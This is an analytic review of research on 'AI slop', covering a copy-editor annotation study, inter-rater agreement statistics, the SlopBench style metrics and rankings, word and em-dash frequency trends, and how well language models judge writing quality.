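Shaib and colleagues hired five professional copy-editors through Upwork, a freelancing platform, at $35 to $45 an hour. In a pilot round, all five coded the same ten news articles and ten search answers, then met to compare results. Most of their disagreements were about method and vocabulary. They had to settle whether to mark every fault or only the most serious ones, and whether "fluency" meant natural-sounding language or correct grammar.

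Three of the five, chosen for the quality of their coding and their availability, continued to the main study. They read each text in full and first judged whether it was slop, yes or no. Then they highlighted the faulty stretches, known as spans, and assigned one or more codes to each. Under the guide, a text could contain a few marked spans and still not be slop overall, and recognising a text as AI-written was not a reason to call it sloppy.

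The 150 news articles came from an earlier study of how well people recognise AI writing. That study paired human-written articles from American publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic with AI-written counterparts by GPT-4o, o1-pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models were given only the headline of the real article and, in some cases, instructions to avoid the obvious signs of AI writing. An editor could therefore find slop in a human-written article or none in an AI-written one, and Shaib and colleagues print a human-written article with slop marked in it.

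Several language models wrote the 100 search answers, using real Bing queries and the web pages those searches had returned. The answers averaged 55 words, compared with 871 for the articles.

Each editor coded 71 articles and 41 search answers. All three editors coded 45 of the same articles and ten of the same answers so that their judgments could be compared. This allows for at most 123 different articles, or 133 with the ten from the pilot, which is fewer than the 150 reported.

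### Measuring agreement when a label is rare

If two editors agree about 90% of articles, that sounds impressive, but some of this agreement would occur even if they answered at random. Statisticians therefore use measures that subtract chance agreement:

agreement score = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of texts on which the two editors agree and c is the share on which we would expect them to agree by chance. The score is 1 for full agreement, 0 for chance level and negative for anything worse than chance. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both have this form but estimate c differently. If the editors call shares a and b of the texts slop, then for kappa

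c = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

This is the chance that both say "slop" plus the chance that both say "not slop". For AC1, with m as the average of a and b,

c = 2m(1 − m)

The two measures can differ widely when a label is rare. In both of these invented cases, two editors read 100 articles and disagree about ten, and each editor calls five of those ten slop.

| | Slop is common | Slop is rare |
|---|---|---|
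| Both say "slop" | 45 | 2 |
| Both say "not slop" | 45 | 88 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement according to kappa | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Chance agreement according to AC1 | 50% | 13% |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

When slop is rare, each editor says "not slop" for 93 articles out of 100. Two people who did that at random would agree on about 87 articles, so editors who agree on 90 get a low kappa. Medical researchers call this the kappa paradox, and it also occurs when doctors look for a rare disease. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports Gwet's objection that chance agreement should never exceed 50%. It also gives a real case in which pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of their judgments about schizoid personality disorder, but one pair had a kappa of 0.57 and an AC1 of 0.76.

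Kappa's low score is still a useful warning if we want to know whether two editors recognise the same slop. In the rare case above, the two editors called 12 articles slop between them but agreed on only two. AC1 is high because they agree about the many articles that neither called slop.

According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, it is inappropriate to apply kappa's verbal grades, such as "fair" and "moderate", to AC1. Shaib and colleagues use these grades for their AC1 scores, so the scores themselves are a safer guide.

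### Agreement about faults without agreement about slop

The revised study gives agreement on the yes-or-no verdict for all texts combined, and its appendix gives agreement for news alone. The commonly quoted ranges (kappa from −0.15 to 0.29 and AC1 from 0.12 to 0.42) are for news.

| Pair of editors | Kappa, news | AC1, news | Kappa, all texts | AC1, all texts | Span overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
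| 1 and 2 | −0.15 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

Shaib and colleagues caution that kappa looks poor partly because slop was uncommon, but low prevalence can't explain most of the disagreement. On average, the editors called 34% of the news articles and 36% of all texts slop, so it was much more common than in the example above. If each editor applied the label to 34% of the articles at random, two editors would agree 55% of the time. With that level of chance agreement, the published scores imply that editors 1 and 3 gave the same verdict on about 68% of the articles, and editors 1 and 2 on only about half. These figures are rough because the editors may have used the label at different rates.

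There were also only 45 shared articles, so sampling error alone could shift each kappa by about 0.3 in either direction. We therefore can't say with any confidence that one pair really agreed more than another, but it is still hard to read these results as strong agreement.

The editors agreed more about which passages were faulty. Span overlap, the share of one editor's highlighting that another editor also highlighted, regardless of code, ranged from 0.64 to 0.80. This range probably overstates their agreement somewhat. Shaib and colleagues report overlap by paragraph, and their published algorithm gives a pair of editors a perfect score wherever neither marked anything. The editors highlighted only about six short spans per text on average, so both probably left many paragraphs in the longer articles unmarked. Unlike kappa, span overlap also doesn't correct for chance agreement.

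Editors 1 and 2 had the highest overlap in what they marked but agreed least on whether an article was slop. They also agreed well on several individual codes, including factuality (kappa 0.61). It seems that they often saw the same problems but differed on how numerous or serious those problems had to be for the whole article to count as slop. Editor 3 marked far more, at about ten spans per text compared with five for editor 1 and three for editor 2.

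Agreement among all three editors about which codes applied to a text was highest for factuality (AC1 of 0.75) and bias (0.73), followed by density (0.55) and coherence (0.51). It was much lower for relevance and tone (both 0.24) and structure (0.15). Kappa was below 0.2 for every code. Even after three rounds of guided discussion, the editors reliably agreed on only some of the codes, and part of this agreement came from their shared judgment that most texts didn't have the fault.

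All three editors marked a few of the same passages. In an article about climate change, a model had attributed a comparison between global warming and steroids to Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, who hadn't made it. Another article promised to reveal a "secret code" printed near the sell-by date on food packaging, then told readers to look for the code near the sell-by date. All three editors also marked as irrelevant a passage on how Roman physicians treated injured gladiators.

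### Which faults went with the verdict

Shaib and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each fault raised the likelihood of a "slop" verdict, with the other faults held constant. In news articles, the significant predictors were poor coherence, unsuitable tone, low density, irrelevance and bias, while the strongest predictors in search answers were factual errors and structural faults such as repetition.

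These differences make sense because people want different things from each kind of text. Someone who types a question into a search engine usually wants one correct answer, and an error may make a 55-word reply worthless. A feature article has to hold a reader's attention for several minutes, so padding and a flat voice do more harm there. A fault in one setting can also be harmless in another. The remark that candles make a home inviting wastes the reader's time in an answer about wax, but it would go unnoticed in a magazine article about candles.

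The editors may also have had trouble checking facts in the news articles. They spent about 10 to 15 minutes on each article, and an invented quotation from a real professor looks much like a genuine one. A weak link between factual errors and the verdict in news could mean that the editors missed errors rather than tolerated them. The search answers were short, which left the editors little padding to mark. Shaib and colleagues suggest that short passages made density, relevance and tone less likely to reach significance.

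Each editor gave the verdict first and marked the faults afterwards, so an editor who had just called an article slop had a reason to look harder for faults. The regressions can therefore show which faults editors cited when they disliked a text, but not whether those faults caused the dislike. Nobody tested this by removing a fault from a text and checking whether the verdict changed.

The three editors also differed widely. In news, density, relevance, factuality and bias all predicted editor 1's verdicts, while only density predicted editor 2's. No code significantly predicted editor 3's. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the editors converged on wordiness as a core sign of slop, which fits the results for two of the three.

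The study is also inconsistent about which codes mattered. Its discussion of the combined data lists factual errors among the faults that editors consistently treated as slop in both kinds of text, but a summary table marks only density, relevance, bias, coherence and tone as significant, and factuality as not significant. The table's list is identical to the list for news, so it probably describes news alone, though the caption doesn't include this. A reader who saw only the table could conclude that accuracy has little to do with whether a text is slop, when the result for search answers was the opposite.

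### Three editors, one language and older models

The editors were native English speakers from North America with 15 to 30 years of experience as copy-editors and writers. People with that background notice faults that others don't, and they may mind them more. The editors also read a definition of slop before giving their verdicts. The study therefore tests whether professionals can apply that definition to a text, and can't show that ordinary readers would choose the same faults unprompted. GPT-5 and two other language models agreed with the editors at about chance level, even though they received the guide.

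All the texts were in English, and what counts as a natural phrase or a suitable tone may differ in other languages. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a study of detecting AI-written text in Hindi, offers a partial comparison, although it doesn't cover slop. Its annotators agreed fairly well about fluency (a chance-corrected score of 0.72) and factuality (0.78), but less about whether a person or a model had written the text (0.54). Fluency there meant correct grammar and readability, which are easier to judge than whether a grammatical sentence sounds natural. Still, the results suggest that people can judge some separate qualities of a text fairly consistently outside English.

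The AI-written articles came from models released in 2024, and newer models may have different faults. The set-up probably also made some faults more common, because a model given only a headline has no interviews to quote and must either invent quotations or leave them out. A newsroom that gave a model a reporter's notes would probably see fewer invented sources, but might see more padding.

### What later researchers have added

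No one seems to have directly replicated the study yet with more editors or newer models. Researchers in 2026 have mostly studied one part of the problem or built their own lists for a particular field. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026), for instance, counts a few faults of style but does not measure truth or usefulness.

Scientific papers have faults that a copy-editor working through the prose could easily miss. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Science or Slop?*, define "scientific slop" as repeated failures in the connections that hold a paper's reasoning together. Each section may look plausible by itself. They measure six patterns:

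- sections, figures and tables that no other section refers to
- later sections that copy earlier ones
- claims in the introduction with nothing leading up to them
- citations of earlier work with no comparison or explanation of why it matters
- diagrams of a method filled with details that don't help to explain it
- tables of results with no concrete example anywhere in the paper

For most of these patterns, the score is the share of items that have the fault. If four of a paper's ten sections, figures and tables are never mentioned elsewhere, the paper scores 0.4 on the first pattern. Only the second pattern closely resembles one of the eleven codes, repetition.

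To test the measures, Oh and colleagues paired 390 AI-generated papers with human-written papers on the same research problems. The AI-generated paper had the worse overall score in 85.9% of pairs. Binoculars, an AI-text detector based on token probabilities, correctly identified the AI-generated paper in 68.7%. But this comparison tests how well the measures distinguish AI-generated from human-written papers, and it is uneven because the human-written papers were all good enough to be accepted by leading venues.

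Their results from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, are better evidence about quality. Papers with higher slop scores tended to get lower reviewer ratings, and the scores separated rejected from accepted papers better than chance in every year from 2017 to 2025. The early years predate ChatGPT, so the measures must be picking up weaknesses that reviewers already disliked in human-written papers.

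People who have to deal with slop at work list different faults. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* drew 15 codes from 1,154 posts by software developers and sorted them into three groups. One group covers damage to quality, including to shared codebases and developers' own skills. Another covers the burden on reviewers and the loss of trust, and the third covers wider pressures, such as employers requiring staff to use AI. Shaib and colleagues' taxonomy describes text because they asked about characteristics of text, whereas the developers were talking about their jobs. An editor who had only the finished document would miss much of what the developers complained about.

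Slop can be a large problem even when readers disagree about where it occurs. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied the phrase "rather than", which has become much more common in papers on language technology. Two of them, both experienced reviewers, labelled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate without knowing which papers they came from. They found almost none of the uses from 2019 annoying, but about one in ten of those from 2026. They seldom picked the same ones, yet each reviewer was annoyed by at least one use in about half of the 2026 papers. A writer who wanted to please both would have to remove many uses that annoyed only one of them.

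## Counting formulaic patterns in AI writing

Editors who disagree about whether an article is slop can still agree that it is forty words too long. Some researchers have therefore stopped asking people whether a text is slop and instead count surface slop, the repeated or inflated patterns that anyone can check without judging whether the text is true or useful.

SlopBench, which Roongta and colleagues published in September 2026, is a detailed attempt to rank language models this way. They wrote 112 tasks by hand: 30 emails, 27 essays, 27 workplace chat messages and 28 social media posts. Each task specifies the writer, the reader, the situation and a length. In one, the writer has to turn down a request for a discount. Eighteen models from eleven developers answered each task up to ten times, which produced 19,928 texts. Repeating the tasks makes it possible to tell whether a model opens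 an email with "Thanks for reaching out" once or habitually.

All three researchers are affiliated with Slashy, a company that sells an AI-assisted email program and chooses which other companies' models to use in it. They published the tasks, outputs and code, so outsiders can recalculate every score. But they didn't register their method in advance, and the public files don't show whether they chose the formula before seeing the results.

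### Four measures and a formula

Each measure runs from 0 to 100, and a higher number means more slop. Length inflation, C, compares a text with the maximum length in the task. If a text has n words and the ceiling is u words, its excess is n/u − 1, or zero if the text is within the limit. For all of a model's texts in one domain,

C = 100 × min(1, average excess)

The measure of repeated openers, T, looks at the first five words of each answer. Let p be the average share of a model's answers to a task that begin with the most common opener, and N the number of answers. Even if all ten answers begin differently, the "most common" opener accounts for one in ten, so the formula subtracts that minimum:

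T = 100 × (p − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

Only exact matches count. "Thanks for sending this over" and "Thank you for sending this" are different openers.

Flattened rhythm, R, is about paragraphs of similar length. If v is the average standard deviation of paragraph lengths within a text, then

R = 100 × max(0, 1 − v(model) / v(human))

Finally, L covers sixteen stock constructions, including "delve", "reach out", groups of three, "not X but Y" and the em dash. A construction scores 0 if the model uses it no more often than people do and 100 if the model uses it at least three times as often, and the score rises linearly in between. A construction that the model uses but that never occurs in the human texts scores 50. L is the average of these scores.

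The human texts are Enron emails, blog posts, tweets and messages from software projects' Discord servers, all from before ChatGPT. The overall formula is

score = 0.35C + 0.30T + 0.20R + 0.15L

Suppose a model writes three answers of 60, 100 and 120 words to a task with an 80-word ceiling. The excesses are 0, 0.25 and 0.5, which average 0.25, so C = 25. If four out of ten answers share an opener, T = 100 × (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 33.3. With R = 40 and L = 30, the score is 8.75 + 10 + 8 + 4.5 = 31.25.

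Roongta and colleagues picked the weights themselves rather than deriving them from readers' judgments. We can see how much this matters by comparing that model (A) with another invented one (B) that keeps to the limit more closely but repeats its openers.

| | C | T | R | L | Score with the published weights | Score with weights 0.20, 0.45, 0.20, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 25 | 33.3 | 40 | 30 | 31.25 | 32.5 |
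| Model B | 5 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 28.25 | 36.5 |

Model B is less sloppy under the published weights but more sloppy under the others. Both results are valid because readers differ in what they notice or care about. A manager who reads a daily message from each of fifty people may care most about length, while a customer who gets a weekly email from the same company will notice the openers.

The same writing can also get different scores in different domains. The blog and tweet collections have no usable paragraph breaks, so SlopBench leaves out R for essays and social posts and rescales the other weights, which would give model A a score of 29.1. In chat, paragraphs in the human messages vary so little in length that every model gets R = 0, but R still carries a fifth of the weight, so model A would score 23.25. This makes chat scores lower than the others even when the writing is no better.

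### An order that keeps changing

The real models score from 21.1 for Kimi K2.6 to 40.6 for Mistral Large. Roongta and colleagues repeatedly drew new random samples of tasks to see where each model could plausibly rank. The last column of this selection shows those ranks, with 1 as the sloppiest.

| Model | Overall | Email | Essays | Chat | Social posts | Plausible rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
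| Mistral Large | 40.6 | 39.9 | 42.6 | 32.1 | 47.8 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 35.6 | 43.4 | 32.1 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 2–3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27.8 | 39.3 | 18.9 | 21.8 | 30.9 | 9–12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.8 | 20.3 | 20.9 | 13.5 | 40.4 | 8–18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 23.1 | 35.7 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 23.0 | 12–18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.1 | 26.9 | 16.7 | 16.1 | 24.6 | 16–18 |

Kimi K2.6 has the lowest overall score but doesn't come first in any domain. We can be fairly confident that Mistral Large is the sloppiest model, but not about much else in the ranking. In 500 trials with random weights, Mistral Large ranked sloppiest 97% of the time and Kimi K2.6 ranked cleanest 58% of the time, but no trial reproduced the full published order.

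Repeated openers affect the ranking most, because T ranges from 24.8 to 91.2 and the other measures vary far less. Some of this repetition is ordinary politeness, since the most common opener in most of the email results was a greeting to the person named in the task. But when Roongta and colleagues removed greetings and headings, T fell by less than nine points for every model, and Mistral Large still scored 90.0.

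The length measure depended on rare, very long replies. Every model's median answer was within the limit, but DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote three replies of more than 2,100 words to a task that asked for 25 to 70. Under the formula, one 2,400-word reply adds as much excess as 33 replies at twice the limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest C, 19.2, but would have scored 8.3 if the formula capped each text separately.

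SlopBench gives a target length, so these results don't mean that models have stopped padding. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) tests 76 models on more than 300 prompts that call for a short reply, such as factual questions and requests for one line of code. It counts the characters beyond a short baseline answer, and the median excess differed about tenfold between models. When a message was too vague to answer, some models wrote at length although a brief question would have been enough. It seems that many models can be brief when given a length, but without one they don't reliably keep an answer to one line when that is all the question needs.

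### Why a detector and a public vote didn't settle it

Roongta and colleagues sought outside confirmation of their ranking by running 18 texts from six of the models through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pangram estimates whether a machine wrote a text, and it correctly rated all 18 as 100% AI-generated. Because the scores were identical, they didn't help confirm the ranking.

They also ran a website where visitors compared two answers to the same task, without seeing the models' names, and marked one or both as sloppy. The site converted the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. After each comparison a model's rating changes by

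32 × (result − expected result)

where a win is 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. If two models have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16, whether it is their tenth comparison or their thousandth. The ratings therefore keep bouncing around however many people vote.

With 142 to 181 comparisons per model, the results were mostly noise. In a simulation where all 18 models were equally sloppy, 90% of ratings fell between 1424 and 1577, as did 15 of the 18 real ratings. The correlation between ratings and slop scores was −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.55 to 0.37. A high rating meant cleaner writing, so a negative correlation would mean that voters tended to agree with the formula. The interval is consistent with moderate agreement, moderate disagreement or no relationship.

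A better method would estimate all the ratings together from the full set of votes, using the kind of formula that links a reward model's scores to people's choices. Roongta and colleagues calculate that they would need about 4,500 balanced votes and at least 46 models for the correlation to be informative. Slashy's public leaderboard gives the votes 40% of the weight, and its ranking correlates only weakly (0.21) with the published one.

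### "Delve" and the em dash

Several well-known signs of AI writing added almost nothing to the scores. In all four domains, the typical model used "delve", "tapestry" and "hope this email finds you" no more often than people did.

"Delve" was the best-known example of a word ChatGPT overuses. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) describes a "puzzle of lexical overrepresentation", meaning that nobody fully understood why ChatGPT put words like "delve" and "intricate" into so many scientific abstracts. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite a study by Kobak and others that examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and found sharp rises in hundreds of such style words in 2023 and 2024.

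Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, examined papers on medRxiv, a server for medical research that hasn't yet been peer reviewed. "Delve" was never common in the abstracts, rising from 0.01% of them before ChatGPT's release to 0.13% afterwards. "Underscore" rose from 0.73% to 4.60%, so after the release it appeared in about 35 times as many abstracts as "delve".

*Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) finds that the notorious words began to decline in April 2024, soon after researchers had drawn attention to them, while the less conspicuous "significant" kept rising. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) finds that "delve" fell in 2025 but "underscore" didn't. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) identifies the 100 words whose frequency in scientific papers changed most unexpectedly in each of nine overlapping three-year periods. Far more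 style words rose and then fell between 2022 and 2025 than in any earlier period, and the change was much smaller for words that reflect a paper's topic.

Either writers started deleting words such as "delve" or models stopped producing them. *Human-LLM Coevolution* suggests that people still use language models but avoid the telltale vocabulary. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which covers 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, favours a change in the models, because only some of the well-known words became less common. SlopBench also supports that explanation for 2026, since nobody edited its texts before the words were counted. However, authors may have been deleting "delve" in 2024, when the models were different, and its routine emails are poor evidence about scientific abstracts.

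The em dash has lasted better as a sign of AI writing, but whether a model's rate looks high depends on the human writing used for comparison. Models in SlopBench averaged between 1.5 and 16.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, while the highest rate in any of the human collections was 0.041. But those collections consist of emails, blog posts, tweets and chat messages, and standard keyboards have no em-dash key. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) used eight published essays for comparison, which averaged 3.23 per 1,000 words and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1 averaged 10.62, which is lower than the highest essay's rate. The later GPT-5.4 averaged only 1.43, and two of Meta's Llama models used none.

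Changes over time in one kind of writing are better evidence. Czuma counted the medRxiv papers with at least one em dash in the Discussion, the section where researchers interpret their results. The share stayed near 4% through 2023, then reached 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. It hardly changed in acknowledgements and data statements, which people have less reason to polish with AI. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) also reports a rise in em dashes in US congressional press releases. Such counts require a source that preserves the original characters. Czuma first tried PubMed, the main database of medical abstracts, and found no em dashes because PubMed replaces them during processing.

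These counts cannot identify a particular AI-written paper. Among 2025 papers with a declaration of AI use in the writing, 32.1% had an em dash in the Discussion, compared with 19.9% of papers without one. Using the em dash as a test would therefore miss about two-thirds of the declared cases and flag about a fifth of the other papers. Some of the undeclared papers were presumably also written with AI.

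### Scoring stories against a list

The EQ-Bench Slop-Score, by the independent developer Samuel Paech, puts more weight on vocabulary. *Output-Space Search* (Materzok, 2026) reports that 60% of the score comes from a list of overused words, 25% from contrasts of the form "not X, but Y" and 15% from a list of three-word phrases.

One way to find candidates for such lists is to divide a phrase's frequency in a model's writing by its frequency in human writing. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, did this with 2,000 pieces of creative writing by Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. After they removed common words such as "against", the phrase "heart hammered ribs" turned out to be 1,192 times as frequent as in human texts, and "voice trembling slightly" 731 times. (Some invented character names had even higher ratios.)

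A phrase with a high ratio can still be rare. If people write something once in ten million words and a model writes it a thousand times as often, it still appears only once in 10,000 words. Someone who reads one short story by the model will probably not see it, but an editor who reads a hundred may see it many times.

The lists also need regular revision. Paech and colleagues found that different model families overuse different phrases, and that some models wrote "It's not X, it's Y" up to 6.3 times as often as people. In SlopBench, the typical model used "not X but Y" no more than people did in emails, chat and social posts, and somewhat more in essays. The two results could differ because of newer models, different kinds of writing or different ways of detecting the pattern.

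Materzok trained a small Qwen3 model to write stories closer to or further from Qwen3's default style. Across about 7,000 stories, the Slop-Score correlated at 0.57 with how much of that style the instructions requested. This is reasonable evidence that the score detects templated wording. Materzok uses it only for that purpose, not as a measure of quality.

### Varied words, repeated phrases

Roongta and colleagues considered counting a narrow vocabulary as slop, but dropped the idea because every model used a more varied vocabulary than the human texts in every domain. They used a standard measure, MTLD, which is roughly the number of words a text can run before repetition pulls the share of different words below a set level. Tweets and chat messages may be too short for a fair test, but the emails were of similar length, and there the models scored between 107.3 and 149.8, compared with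 101.5 for people.

*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) seems to find the opposite. A collection of about eight million words by various models contained 46,260 different words, compared with 122,758 in a human collection of the same size. The number of different four-word phrases was 69% of the total in the AI texts and 89% in the human texts. The models wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times, and the people wrote it 870 times.

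Both results can be true because MTLD measures variety within one text, while Massaro pooled thousands. A model can use varied, even unusual, words in one answer and then repeat them in the next. A comparison by Tudino and Qin, mentioned by Zamaraeva and colleagues, fits this explanation. It found that ChatGPT's social-science prose used more rare academic words than human prose and was also more formulaic. But part of the difference Massaro found may come from the collection of texts. If several models answered the same prompts, their texts would share phrases because they shared topics.

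Massaro also compared two books about a life in a time of technological upheaval. One is *The Inner Life of an AI*, a "memoir" that ChatGPT generated in 2022, and the other is *The Education of Henry Adams*, cut to a similar length. "As an AI" occurs 110 times in the memoir, about once every 280 words, while Adams's most frequent three-word phrase, "he could not", occurs 22 times. To describe the whole distribution, Massaro ranked the phrases in each book from most to least common and fitted

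frequency = constant × rank^m

For four-word phrases, m was −0.372 in the memoir and −0.037 in Adams. A phrase ten times further down the list is therefore about 58% less frequent in the memoir, but only about 8% less frequent in Adams, who has hardly any favourite phrases. Massaro expected the gap to widen after treating forms such as "learn" and "learned" as one word, but it barely changed.

Massaro concludes that people express more ideas than models in the same number of words. He assumes that different wording means different content, which he admits is coarse. Padding is often one idea repeated in different words, and a phrase count would treat this as variety.

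Repetition can also be deliberate. Samuel Beckett's short prose work *Lessness* introduces no new words in its second half. It also repeats four-word phrases far more than the ChatGPT memoir does, so it would rank as the sloppiest text in Massaro's study on this measure.

A text can also avoid every listed pattern and still be bad. These counts leave out most of what Shaib and colleagues had their editors look for, including relevance, coherence and factual accuracy. Materzok quotes excerpts from a story with a fairly low Slop-Score of 34, in which the narrator makes a grandmother's famous plum sauce. In the excerpts, the first ingredient is apples and no plums go into the pot. A company choosing a model for customer emails could use these measures to check whether every customer will get the same first line, but someone would still have to read the emails to see whether they answer the customers'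 questions.

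## Whether software can judge slop as readers do

Checking whether every customer email answers the question takes time, so software that matched a good editor's judgments would be more useful than a count of stock phrases. Shaib and colleagues tested several kinds of software against their copy-editors' labels and found none that could have replaced an editor.

### Predicting the verdict from measurable features

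Some of the eleven codes have rough automatic counterparts. One measure of information density counts a text's verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions, makes some adjustments and divides by the number of words. Before any adjustments, "Candles create a warm and inviting atmosphere in any home" scores 5/10, or 0.5. "Iron the wax through a paper towel" scores 2/7, or 0.29, although it's the one that helps remove wax from a carpet. The measure counts "warm" and "inviting" as ideas whether or not the reader needed them. Shaib and colleagues found no reliable automatic measure for three of the five faults they list as significant.

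They also gave simple statistical models many features at once, including word lengths, punctuation, the length of noun phrases and how deeply clauses nest. They scored the models by AUROC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text that the editors called slop than to a randomly chosen text that they didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best two models used only sentence structure and reached 0.64 ± 0.06 and 0.68 ± 0.09, so they would order about two pairs in three correctly. A different set of features did best for news articles alone, so it is too early to conclude that slop is mainly a matter of syntax.

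A reward model that Chakrabarty and others built to score the quality of paragraphs did little better. Its scores had a correlation of 0.25 with the slop verdict in news and 0.15 in search answers, so they accounted for about 6% and 2% of the variation. They correlated more strongly with the number of passages the editors marked, at 0.48 in news and 0.19 in search answers.

### Asking a language model for the verdict

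Shaib and colleagues then gave three language models the editors' guide and asked each whether a text was slop. In this table, precision is the share of texts the model labeled slop that the editors also labeled slop, and recall is the share of texts the editors labeled slop that the model also labeled slop.

| Judge | Texts called slop | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
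| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| o3-mini | 7% | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Editors | 34% | | | |

The editors called about a third of the texts slop, so a judge that picked texts at random would have a precision of about 0.34. GPT-5's precision was barely higher, and DeepSeek-V3's was lower.

But the editors' kappas with one another ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 across all texts, so the models agreed with the editors about as well as the editors agreed among themselves. No software can reliably reproduce a verdict that readers disagree on this much. The models differed more clearly from the editors in leniency, as the editors called at least four times as many texts slop as any model did.

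### Finding the faulty passages

The editors agreed more about which passages were faulty, so finding those passages is a fairer test of the software. Precision and recall are based on the characters that both the software and the editors highlighted. The study's text and its table give different figures.

| Model | Precision / recall in the text | Precision / recall in the table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 0.08 / 0.12 | 0.14 / 0.11 |
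| GPT-5, five examples | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.13 / 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen-7B | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.32 / 0.30 |

On either set of figures, GPT-5 missed at least four-fifths of what the editors highlighted. Shaib and colleagues argue that GPT-5 can find some relevant passages because its recall is higher than its precision, but in the table its recall is lower. Examples changed GPT-5's choices only moderately.

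Shaib and colleagues trained Qwen-7B, a small open model, on the editors' highlights and on corrections from an earlier writing project. About a third of what the model highlighted matched the editors' marks. That might help an editor who can ignore the rest, but the model is too inaccurate to delete passages unsupervised.

In a further test on news articles, GPT-5 looked for one fault at a time. It marked something in 80% of articles, and the editors did so in 82%. Shaib and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 largely agreed with the editors about which articles contained faults, but its precision was 0.81, and random guessing would score about 0.82 because the editors marked 82% of articles. Within articles, its highlights covered only 3% of what the editors had marked.

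A breakdown in the appendix suggests even weaker agreement. GPT-5 marked low density in every article and bias in 91%, while the editors marked them in 32% and 14%. (If GPT-5 found low density in every article, the figure of 80% for any fault can't describe the same articles.) GPT-5 called almost nothing slop when asked for an overall verdict, but found most faults in most articles when asked about each one separately. Anyone who uses a model to judge slop should check how much its answers depend on the question.

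### How newer judges compare with people

These tests used models from 2025, and no one seems to have repeated them with newer ones. Work on related tasks suggests that models have trouble judging writing more generally. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested whether 14 language models could tell which of two texts people preferred. They were right 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. Specialised reward models were right 58.2% of the time. Models that were better at reasoning did no better on this task.

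Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, collected about 3,000 judgments of literature reviews from 105 researchers, who judged reviews on topics they knew. The guidelines warned the researchers not to give too much weight to fluent prose. AI systems won only 23% of the decisive comparisons with human drafts. When existing AI judges ranked the same systems, their ranking had a correlation of only 0.467 with the experts'. The AI judges did worst at assessing how a review organised its field and what research it suggested. After Zhao and colleagues calibrated a judge with examples of expert decisions, the correlation rose to about 0.78, roughly the level at which experts agreed with one another. A model seems able to learn a particular group's standards fairly well, but only after someone has collected that group's judgments.

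In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared pairs of AI-written research reports and agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The test covered only ten pairs, and the confidence interval for the model's agreement rate runs from 54% to 80%, so the model may agree with experts no more often than another expert would.

Such comparisons can overstate how well software does. When several people's labels are pooled, their individual quirks partly cancel out, so the pooled label is easier to agree with than any one person's. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) corrects for this with a matched human baseline. In one task, three frontier models rated how well programmers' notes explained why they had changed some code. On the most disputed notes, the models had agreement scores between 0.50 and 0.56, well above the 0.40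 between people. But the matched baseline was 0.57, so none of the models did better than people. On the readability of code, all three scored significantly below the baseline. Neither task involves ordinary prose, but the same correction would apply to judgments of slop.

Some qualities may be harder for models to judge than others. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares two open models with experts on 1,600 summaries. Both models agreed with the experts on fluency less than chance would predict.

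High agreement between AI judges does not show that they agree with readers. In *RWGBench* (2026), which tests how well models write the "related work" section of a paper, GPT-5.5 ranked pairs of texts in the same order as Claude and Gemini more than 93% of the time. Yet one section got the highest possible score for writing quality even though it cited none of the papers cited in the original section. Judges that all reward the same smooth prose can agree with one another while misjudging the scholarship.

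### Who wrote it and whether it is any good

AI-text detectors are much better at their own task than any of these judges are at theirs, but using one as a slop filter would confuse a text's origin with its quality. If a person and a model happened to write the same apology for a late parcel, word for word, the two apologies would be equally good, even though a detector would have to label them differently to be correct. Editing can also improve an AI-written draft without changing where it came from.

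A detector is even less help when every text is machine-written. Roongta and colleagues point out that an authorship label doesn't distinguish such texts by how they read. A company that filtered its reports with a detector would throw out good AI-assisted work and keep any padding its staff wrote themselves.

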